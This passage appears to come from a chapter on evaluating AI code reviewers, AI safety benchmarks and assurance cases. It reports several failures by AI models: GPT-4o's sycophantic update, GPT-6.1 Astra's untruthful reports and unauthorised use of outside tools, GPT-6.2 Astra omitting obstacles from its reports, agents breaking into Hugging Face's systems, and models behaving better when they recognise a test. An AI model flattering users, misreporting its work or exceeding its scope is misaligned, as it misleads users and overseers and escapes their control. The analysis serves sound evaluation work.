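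Suppose 1,000 bugs arrive in new patches. Human reviewers catch 800, and the other 200 enter the kernel. If Sashiko finds 53.6% of those 200, it finds 107. The test doesn't measure how many of the other 800 Sashiko would have found, so the published result is consistent with Sashiko finding either fewer bugs than the human reviewers or more. Its total would be 507 if it found 400 of the 800, and 857 if it found 750.

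The same method could make people look better than Sashiko. Researchers would collect only bugs that Sashiko had missed and count how many of those bugs human reviewers caught. Sashiko would score zero, so the human reviewers would come out ahead by catching even one.

The result is more useful as evidence of what Sashiko can add to human review. In the example, human reviewers alone catch 80% of the 1,000 bugs, and the two together would catch 907, or about 91%. The gain would be smaller if developers ignored some of Sashiko's comments, or if human reviewers came to rely on it and checked less themselves. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and Sashiko may do worse on those.

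The developers are less precise about false alarms. They put the rate "well within 20% range" after a limited number of manual checks, and say most of these are in a grey zone. They don't say whether 20% of Sashiko's reports are wrong or whether it wrongly reports a bug in 20% of sound patches. If sound patches are much more common than faulty ones, the second would mean that most of its reports are false. The developers probably mean the first, since they seem to have checked a sample of reports. If so, most of Sashiko's comments would be worth maintainers' time, but a few manual checks by the tool's own developers are weak evidence for this.

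### A fair comparison with human reviewers

To compare Sashiko with people, researchers need bugs that human reviewers caught as well as bugs they missed. When a reviewer points out a mistake on the kernel's public mailing lists, the developer usually sends a corrected patch, and both versions stay in the archive. Researchers could give Sashiko the first version without the human comments and see whether it finds the same mistake. If they combined these cases with the 1,000 missed bugs, in the proportion in which caught and missed bugs occur, they could calculate recall for Sashiko and for human reviewers on the same set.

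An even better study would have people and Sashiko review new patches without access to each other's comments. Researchers would then follow the patches for a year or more and add any bugs that turn up. They would also have to check every comment for false alarms and record how long each review took. The results would show which kinds of bug only people find and which only Sashiko finds, and a project needs to know this to decide how to divide the work.

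GitHub's Copilot and another tool, Augment Code, already comment on curl's pull requests alongside the human reviewers. Stenberg says these comments regularly identify problems that the developers then fix, and the project's code would be worse without them. He hasn't published counts of what each kind of reviewer catches, so his account shows that the tools add something but not how much. curl still merges bugs that both the tools and the human reviewers miss, and he sees the tools as helping the human reviewers without replacing them.

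## Two OpenAI release decisions and the role of safety tests

AI companies rely on test scores when they decide whether to release a model, much as software teams rely on reviews and scans before they merge a change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after it did well in standard evaluations and a trial with users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. In September 2026, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A few bad results were enough to cancel Astra's release, although many good results had not been enough to justify releasing the GPT-4o update.

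### The tests on the GPT-4o update

OpenAI regularly gives the models in ChatGPT further training. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system rates them with a set of reward signals, and answers like the highly rated ones become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes combined in the April update. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

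The update then went through the usual checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Expert spot checks | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
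| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and launched the update because users in the trial had liked it.

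The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

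### A user trial that favoured flattery

The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. Training had favored answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-up ratings and other signs of approval. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's evaluation of their revised prompt had a similar problem, because they tuned and scored the prompt on the same 40 pull requests.

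OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from April 29, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of relying on such answers, and ratings of individual answers can't measure that harm.

A small trial can also miss harm that is rare but affects many people once the product is widely released. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 10,000 users would include about one such person, whose rating would hardly change the average. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would mean 50,000 people seriously harmed.

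OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers. The testers were right this time, but how much weight their doubts deserve depends on how often they also doubt models that turn out to be fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, one more doubt carries little information. A company can measure this rate by recording testers' verdicts before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

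After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. OpenAI also planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to hands-on testing.

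### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, poor results on deception did help to stop a launch. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on September 28, 2026, in an article that also appears in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. Its reports to users about what it had or hadn't done weren't always truthful. It also had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it would continue with a task without asking permission and at times turn to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

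Reuters repeated both points in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* and added that OpenAI had not immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. A model that stopped at every obstacle would score very well on a scope test but be almost useless. Readers therefore need a task-completion score to interpret a scope score, just as they need a reviewer's recall to interpret its false positive rate.

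Much about the decision is not public. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the Journal's report didn't name the two evaluations on which the model did worse. Neither the Journal nor Reuters gives the scores, the number of test cases, or the level a model has to reach. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed OpenAI's standard or fell far below it.

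OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the safety summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what people want. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

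This is similar to one of the two faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI evidently doesn't hold back every model that becomes less candid in some respect. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, or the scope problem may have been the deciding factor in September. The published reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't include the scores needed to tell.

The September decision is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to let poor behaviour block a launch, but that promise may not have been the main reason for the decision. OpenAI was under scrutiny after a summer of security incidents with its AI agents. It also had less to lose by waiting because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market.

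### Why a failed test counts for more than a passed one

Calling a deployment safe is a claim about every serious danger in its use. One confirmed failure can refute that claim, but passing a test supports it only for the dangers the test covers.

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being prone to exceeding its scope and, independently, a 5% chance of being prone to flattery. The developer tests only for the scope fault. The test catches 80% of the models that have it and wrongly fails 10% of those that don't.

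| | Chance of scope fault | Chance of flattery fault | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| After a pass | 1.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| After a failure | 30% | 5% | 33% |

Failing the scope test more than triples the overall risk, while passing it reduces the risk by only about a third. Even a perfect scope test couldn't bring the risk below 5%, because it wouldn't measure flattery. Adding a flattery test of the same quality would help more, reducing the risk to about 2.3% for a model that passed both. GPT-4o's good results in maths and coding likewise did not change the risk of sycophancy.

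A failed test doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. In this example, 70% of the models that fail don't have the scope fault. Holding the release can still be the right choice if

P(fault, given failure) × C(harm) > C(delay).

If the scope fault would cause 100 units of harm and a delay would cause 10, the expected harm from the fault after a failed test is 30 units, so waiting is worthwhile. After a passed test, the expected harm falls to 1.2 units, and the scope fault alone would no longer justify a delay.

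The developer also needs to check whether the test itself is faulty, as it was for many of the failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some false failures are almost inevitable in a large set of tests, for the same reason that Airbnb's engineers needed a stricter threshold when they made seven comparisons. Repeating a test until the model passes is a worse mistake, because a faulty model that fails 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A developer can avoid both problems by deciding beforehand how many times to run each test and which results will block a release.

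A model can get a perfect score on a safety test and still pose some of the risk that the test covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation of whether a model will exceed its scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI built the evaluation after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

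A result of 0% is stronger evidence when it comes from more cases. If a model has no failures in n independent cases, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 / n, with 95% confidence. With 300 cases, that is 1%, so the model could exceed its scope in up to 10,000 of a million similar tasks from customers. The result also applies only to the model OpenAI tested, and the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short on scope.

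Passing a safety test is even weaker evidence if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI found more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects test results to become more misleading over time, and so reads similar scores as a sign that safety is getting worse. This is a good reason for caution, but the scores alone don't show how differently the model would behave outside a test.

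### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

OpenAI's missing sycophancy test is an example of a common problem. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks that test AI systems for harmful behaviour such as bias, toxic language and compliance with dangerous requests. They sorted the benchmarks by what people knew about the risks:

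- 170 tested known risks with prepared prompts.
- 33 searched for new forms of risks that people already expected.
- Five covered problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but rarely included in safety tests.
- Two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

OpenAI's researchers knew about sycophancy, but the company's release tests didn't include it, so it belonged in the third group. Only 72 of the benchmarks listed the risks they left out, so people who rely on the others have to identify the missing risks themselves.

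Most of the benchmarks also don't estimate how likely harm is in use. For 166 of them, the main or only result is a pass rate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues suggest combining this rate with the share of real requests that fall into each category:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

They illustrate the formula with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, and request shares from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for their figures.

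| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxic language | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper gives about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from its inputs. Its main point still holds after correction, because refusal rates that all look high correspond to frequencies that differ by a factor of about 800. The estimates are rough, since real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the test prompts.

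Severity matters as well as frequency, because one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than hundreds about sexual content. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those justify the distinction with something like earlier research or an industry standard.

Another example in the review estimates what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform. It multiplies a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by four other factors: the share of requests that try to provoke such failures (1%), the share of failures that lead to legal action (0.2%), the number of requests per year (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591). The product is about $14,000 a year. Only the first of the five numbers comes from the benchmark, and the same failure rate would cost a larger platform much more.

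The reviewers also question what many scores measure. For instance, halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users, because few benchmarks check their scales against real outcomes. About 68% of the benchmarks use single exchanges, although people hold long conversations with chatbots. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI emphasized how interactions change over time, which suggests that the difference matters for sycophancy.

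Most benchmarks test a model without the people and systems around it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues built a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In one category, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, because the researchers assumed that 59% of the teenagers used its platform and only 3% used Anthropic's. The estimate depends on many such assumptions, but two models with the same score can do very different amounts of harm.

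The review concludes that current benchmarks are an "inadequate basis" for claiming that a deployment is safe. That conclusion is well supported if it means benchmarks can't establish safety by themselves. But the counts don't show that any particular benchmark is poor. A narrow test can be excellent at what it covers, and a developer can combine several. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as rough trends.

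### How benchmark developers evaluate their own products

Some people who build safety benchmarks don't use published ones to evaluate products. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five benchmark developers, four of them in industry, for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The developers thought benchmarks should measure progress, allow comparisons between models and help outsiders hold companies to account. But those in industry said they evaluate their own systems with simulated attacks, usage logs and user feedback.

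Several benchmark developers didn't know whether anyone used their published benchmarks, so they had little reason to maintain them. Only one regularly updated his. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset, because companies may train new models on any prompt he makes public. Another developer worried that safety benchmarks could give companies "a false sense" of safety.

Five people, mostly from the researchers' professional network, can't show what is normal in the industry. Their preference for internal tests is plausible, though, because a company can adjust these tests to its product and learn from new failures. But outsiders can rarely examine them. With GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, OpenAI's internal tests caught the problem, but the public can't check how well they measured it. Li, Tang and colleagues argue that companies need both public benchmarks and internal tests, and should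 publish at least a general description of their internal methods.

### What benchmarks do well

A fixed benchmark works well for detecting whether a new model is worse than the old one, because many of the benchmark's faults matter less in a comparison. If a few labels are wrong, both models are scored against the same wrong labels. The failure rate on the test also doesn't have to equal the rate of harm in use, as long as a higher failure rate usually means more harm. Jain described GPT-6.1 Astra's problems as regressions from its predecessor, and OpenAI could establish that they were regressions only by comparing the two models.

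People testing a model by hand would struggle to notice some regressions. Suppose the share of bad answers rises from 5% to 10%. Even with 100 test cases per model, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. With 1,000 cases, the margin would be about two points, and the rise would be clear. An automated benchmark can run that many cases on every update at little cost.

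A benchmark can also preserve what a company has learned from a failure. OpenAI's testers noticed in 2025 that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but other testers might not notice the next time. OpenAI responded partly by adding a sycophancy test, which lets testers give every later model the same questions. The GPT-4o case therefore supports building better benchmarks as well as being cautious about relying on them.

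Another advantage of public benchmarks is that outsiders can repeat them. One developer interviewed by Li, Tang and colleagues said people could use these benchmarks to hold companies accountable, independently of the companies' own development work. Outsiders can use an internal test this way only if the company lets them run it.

These strengths depend on using the same test for each model and on developers not training the new model to pass it. A company that has trained a model on similar prompts needs new ones for the final measurement, just as a test of an AI reviewer needs a held-out set.

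### Which system a result describes

A test result applies to the configuration tested, meaning a particular version of the model with its instructions, tools, settings and safeguards. The choice of harness changed recall on SecPRBench by about 8 points, and safety test results also depend on the configuration. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt that Sunday night to reduce the flattery, it left the model itself unchanged, but a sycophancy score from before the change would no longer have described the product.

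Safeguards outside the model can also make a large difference. OpenAI measured its 48% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards, so it isn't the rate customers would have seen. OpenAI also says, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, though nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this. A developer who wants to rely on safeguards needs a test that includes them.

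According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute's September 2026 test of pre-release GPT-6 Astra ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, such as its cyber classifiers, so it doesn't measure the released product. A developer can compare results with and without the safeguards to learn how much depends on them and what would happen if they failed.

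Mistakes in setting up a test can also change its result. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations, according to the change log of the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, a reader who compared a later model's score with GPT-6 Astra's old one could have attributed a difference caused by the updated test to the models themselves.

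Yu, Engelmann and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version and access date, the settings, the system prompt, the scoring rules and the version of any judge model. For a product with tools, the record also needs to include the permissions and safeguards. A developer can then compare the record with the product before release and repeat the relevant tests if anything differs. For example, if a company tests a coding agent that can only read files and then lets customers give it permission to delete them, the company needs to rerun the scope tests with that permission switched on.

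## Combining benchmark results with other evidence in an assurance case

An AI reviewer that found all 265 flaws in SecPRBench could still miss about 1.1% of similar flaws. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 test cases. Engineers who build aircraft and other dangerous machines met this limit decades ago, so they combine test results with other evidence in an assurance case. A company that releases an online payment service can write one too. But an assurance case can give false comfort. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, did not adequately address a fire hazard that killed 14 people in 2006.

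### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Suppose a reviewer misses a share p of all flaws, and each flaw in a test is an independent random draw from the flaws it will meet in use. It finds any one flaw with probability 1 − p, so it finds all n flaws in the test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this probability to 5%:

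(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

If a reviewer catches all n flaws in a benchmark, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applied to GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on scope. With 265 flaws, the limit is about 1.1%. If the true miss rate were higher, the reviewer would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flaws without a miss. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7 / n, so the team would then need about 47,000 flaws.

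It would be hard to collect 30,000 cases. Yang and colleagues started with more than 7,000 security records and ended up with 265 usable cases. At that rate, 30,000 cases would require about 800,000 records, far more than the CVE list contains.

The rule also fails if the test cases aren't independent or don't resemble the flaws that occur in deployment. Ten near-copies of one flaw provide little more information than one copy.

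### What two papers from 1993 found about very reliable software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies the same formula to software for uses such as aircraft control. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

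Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that cause failures rarely. The paper also cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused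 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Targets as strict as these can still be sensible. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an aircraft system with one failure per billion hours would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

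Most web services don't need extremely high reliability. A payment service that is allowed to fail on 1 in 10,000 ordinary payments could run 30,000 realistic test payments in an afternoon. If none failed, testing alone would support the claim that the service stays within that limit.

### Why attackers break the calculation

Those 30,000 payments show how the service handles ordinary customers. Suppose it pays a refund twice if someone requests it twice within a hundredth of a second. Honest customers might do this once in 100 million payments, or once in 5,000 years of ordinary use, so the test would almost certainly miss the fault. An attacker may take an afternoon to find the fault and write a program that triggers it. The program can then send such requests all day, and nearly every one will succeed.

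Under attack, p can change after the release even if the software doesn't, because p also depends on who is attacking, what they know and how much they could steal.

A team can estimate how often an AI reviewer misses accidental mistakes from a good sample of past ones, because developers don't choose those mistakes to fool the reviewer. But the miss rate doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to find and use one of the missed flaws.

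### The parts of an assurance case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Its definition of deployment includes both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks, so a safety case has to state which users and tasks it covers.

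An assurance case has these parts:

- The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "no customer can read another customer's invoices".
- The context is the version, settings, users and attackers that the claim covers.
- The argument explains why a set of smaller claims, taken together, makes the main claim true.
- The evidence consists of test results, records and other facts that support the smaller claims.
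- The doubts are specific reasons why a claim could be false even though the evidence is accurate. Specialists call them defeaters.

For example, a developer may cite a reviewer's finding 78% of the flaws in SecPRBench as evidence that few serious flaws remain in a product. The developer has to explain why the product's flaws resemble those in the benchmark, since the obvious objection is that they don't.

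Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that more evidence should increase confidence in a claim but can rarely remove all doubt. The remaining doubt may matter more than the number in the claim. Suppose a team is 95% sure that the chance of a serious theft is below 1 in 10,000, but has no idea how high the chance is if its argument is wrong. In the worst case theft is then certain, and the overall chance is

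0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 5%.

Another 100,000 test payments would hardly change this result. The team can reduce it only by finding out how its argument could be wrong, or by limiting the damage if the argument is wrong.

### A case for an online payment service

Suppose the company behind the invoice program has added a service that lets customers pay invoices and receive refunds. Its developers made 1,000 changes to build it. The AI reviewer from the earlier example, with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 10%, flagged 113 of them. The team checked every report, found that 15 described real flaws, and fixed those.

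The earlier calculation assumed that 20 of the changes were vulnerable. A real team wouldn't know this number, but it can estimate it by dividing the number of confirmed flaws by the reviewer's recall. That gives 15 / 0.75 = 20, so about five flaws remain. The recall figure comes from a test like Airbnb's, using the company's own past vulnerabilities. The reviewer found 30 out of 40. With so few cases, the true recall could be from 60% to 86%, so between about two and ten flaws could remain. Chance variation in the number of confirmed flaws widens this range.

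The reviewer also did much worse than its average on access flaws, which let one customer see or change something that belongs to another. It found only four of the 10 access flaws among the 40 past vulnerabilities, compared with 26 of the other 30. In a payment service, an access flaw could let a thief redirect somebody else's refund.

The team therefore doesn't try to argue that the service has no flaws. Its main claim is that, during a three-month release to at most 2,000 customers, an outside attacker will not steal more than €60,000 or obtain customers' card numbers. The context includes these facts:

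- Attackers may be strangers or registered customers. The company deals with dishonest staff in a separate case.
- The bank, whose systems the company's developers can't change, limits payouts to €20,000 a day.
- Every morning at eight, an employee compares the bank's record of payouts with the invoices, and stops further payouts if they don't match.
- Customers enter their card details on a page run by a separate payment company, so the service never receives them.

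The argument rests on three claims: few serious flaws remain, limits outside the code cap the loss, and the team will respond quickly to an attack. Suppose a thief takes the bank's daily limit of €20,000 on Monday after the morning check, and another €20,000 just after midnight. Tuesday's check should expose the theft when the loss is €40,000. If it fails, the thief can take another €20,000 early on Wednesday, before that day's check. The loss then reaches €60,000 but goes no higher, even if the code has dozens of flaws, as long as the bank's limit holds and at least one of the two checks works.

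The claim about card numbers is harder to support. The service doesn't have card numbers, so a thief can't take them from it, but a thief could alter the payment link so that customers type their details into a fake page. The team records this possibility as a doubt.

### What each kind of evidence adds

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Few flaws remain, because the reviewer can find flaws like those tested | That the reviewer finds flaws in this company's code |
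| Test on the company's past flaws | Few flaws remain, with an estimate for each type | Recall on types of flaw the company has never found |
| Static analysis | Few flaws of known patterns remain, such as injection | That the code follows the company's own rules |
| Fuzzing | Few flaws remain in the handling of malformed requests | That valid requests do the right thing |
| Human threat modelling, in which people list likely attacks | All three claims, because it shows which dangers they must cover | That the protections work, or that the list is complete |
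| Penetration test | Few flaws remain that skilled people can exploit in the time allowed | What an attacker with more time could do |
| Staged release | The loss is capped, because few people and little money are exposed | How attackers will behave when there is more to steal |
| Monitoring | The response is quick | That it detects thefts disguised as ordinary payments |
| Bug bounty | The response is quick, because outsiders can report flaws | Whether few reports mean few flaws or few people looking |
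| Time to patch | The response is quick once somebody reports a flaw | How long unknown flaws stay open |

The public benchmark is the least specific evidence in the table. It helped the team pick a reviewer, but it adds little to the assurance case once the team has results on past flaws in its own code.

Some evidence is more useful in combination. A fuzzer normally detects only that a program has crashed or stopped responding. If the developers add a rule that a transfer must not change the total in all accounts, the fuzzer will also detect requests that create money. It still won't detect a refund that goes to the wrong customer, because the total stays the same. To catch this, somebody has to add a rule that a refund must go back to the card used for the payment.

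Such rules come from threat modelling. A developer, a security engineer and someone from finance might spend a day asking how a thief could get money out of the service. They might list refunding another customer's purchase, collecting the same refund twice, and changing the bank account that receives the payments. The team can turn each idea into a test and add the rule it would break to the AI reviewer's instructions. The team can't test for attacks it hasn't thought of, so the company also pays for a penetration test.

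In this example, two testers spend ten days on the service and find that a customer can redirect another customer's refund by changing a number in the request. This refutes the claim that customers can't touch each other's money. The developers fix the flaw and write a script that tries every type of request while logged in as the wrong customer. The script finds a second flaw of the same kind.

To test the monitoring, the team stages 20 thefts between test accounts, and the morning check catches all of them. By the rule of three, the check could still miss up to about 15% of thefts like these. It might do worse against a real thief, who can choose a method the staged thefts didn't include.

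The staged release also lets the bank estimate how often ordinary payments fail. If 2,000 customers make ten payments a month each, the service will handle 60,000 payments in three months. If none goes wrong, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 20,000. This doesn't show that the service is secure, because a thief who knows about a flaw may wait until the bank raises its limit.

The longest time to patch matters more than the typical time. Suppose the company fixed 12 severe flaws in the past two years, half within three days, but needed 40 days for one because another company had to repair its software first. An attacker would have had more than a month to use that flaw. The case should include the longest time as well as the median, and what the team would do while waiting for a fix, such as switching off refunds.

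### Why the catch rates of separate layers don't multiply

The service has several layers of protection, and multiplying their miss rates can be misleading. Suppose the company tries three of the layers on an old version of the invoice program with 20 known flaws, five of them access flaws.

| Layer | Access flaws found (of 5) | Other flaws found (of 15) | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | 2 | 13 | 75% |
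| Static analyser | 0 | 9 | 45% |
| Penetration test | 2 | 8 | 50% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 0.25 × 0.55 × 0.50, or about 7%, so all three layers together should miss about 1.4 of the 20 flaws. Doing the calculation separately for each type gives

access flaws: 5 × 3/5 × 5/5 × 3/5 = 1.8

other flaws: 15 × 2/15 × 6/15 × 7/15 ≈ 0.4.

The total is now 2.2, more than 50% higher, and most of it consists of the access flaws that worry the team most. This calculation still assumes that the layers are independent for each type of flaw. If the penetration testers found the same two access flaws as the AI reviewer, three would remain. A team that knows only the overall recall figures can't rule out that the other layers would also miss all five flaws the reviewer missed.

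Engineers made the same mistake with aircraft software. They hoped to get extreme reliability by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking a majority vote on each result. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two of them fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

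Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separate versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, as AI reviewers did in SecPRBench. Rarer shared failures are very hard to detect by testing. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would predict. After 100 years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

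Extra layers are still worth having, especially when they depend on different things. In the payment service, a missed access check has no effect on the bank's payout limit. But if one administrator's password could be used both to change the service's code and to ask the bank for a higher limit, a thief would need only that password to get past both layers. A case that relies on several layers has to list what they share, such as passwords, staff, suppliers and AI models.

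The same problem affects the morning check. If it misses 15% of thefts, the chance of missing the same theft two mornings in a row may be higher than 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, because a theft disguised well enough to pass on Tuesday will probably pass on Wednesday too.

### The release decision

Before the release, someone who didn't work on the service reviews the case for ways it could be wrong. The team records each doubt and its response.

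| Doubt | Response | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviewer misses most access flaws | A script tries every type of request as the wrong customer, after every change | Low for rules that the script covers |
| A thief could send customers to a fake payment page | A program outside the service checks the payment link every five minutes | Up to five minutes of stolen card numbers |
| One stolen password could defeat both the code and the payout limit | The bank requires two people to approve a higher limit | Low |
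| The morning check could miss a disguised theft twice in a row | The bank sends an alert whenever payouts reach €15,000 in a day | Moderate, because staff may ignore alerts |

The second doubt defeats the team's original claim, since a thief could collect some card numbers before the program raises the alarm. The company can delay the release until it has better protection, or weaken the claim and decide whether the weaker version is acceptable. It chooses to claim "no more than 50 card numbers", based on how many customers pay in the busiest five minutes. The head of payments accepts the remaining risks in writing.

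The company then releases the service to 2,000 customers for three months. It couldn't use the same case for all of its customers, because they would need a payout limit far above €20,000. Any of these events reopens the decision:

- A provider updates the AI reviewer's model, or the team changes its instructions or tools. The team then repeats the test on its 40 past flaws.
- Somebody finds a serious flaw of a type that the case treats as covered.
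- A staged theft gets past the morning check, or the bank lets through a test payout above the limit. Either event also stops all payouts immediately.
- A severe flaw stays open for more than seven days.
- The company wants to add customers, raise the limit or introduce a feature such as payments abroad.

The team wrote this list before the release because agreeing on a reason to stop will be harder once customers depend on the service. The claim expires after three months, and the company then needs a new assurance case to continue.

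### What rules and proposals ask for

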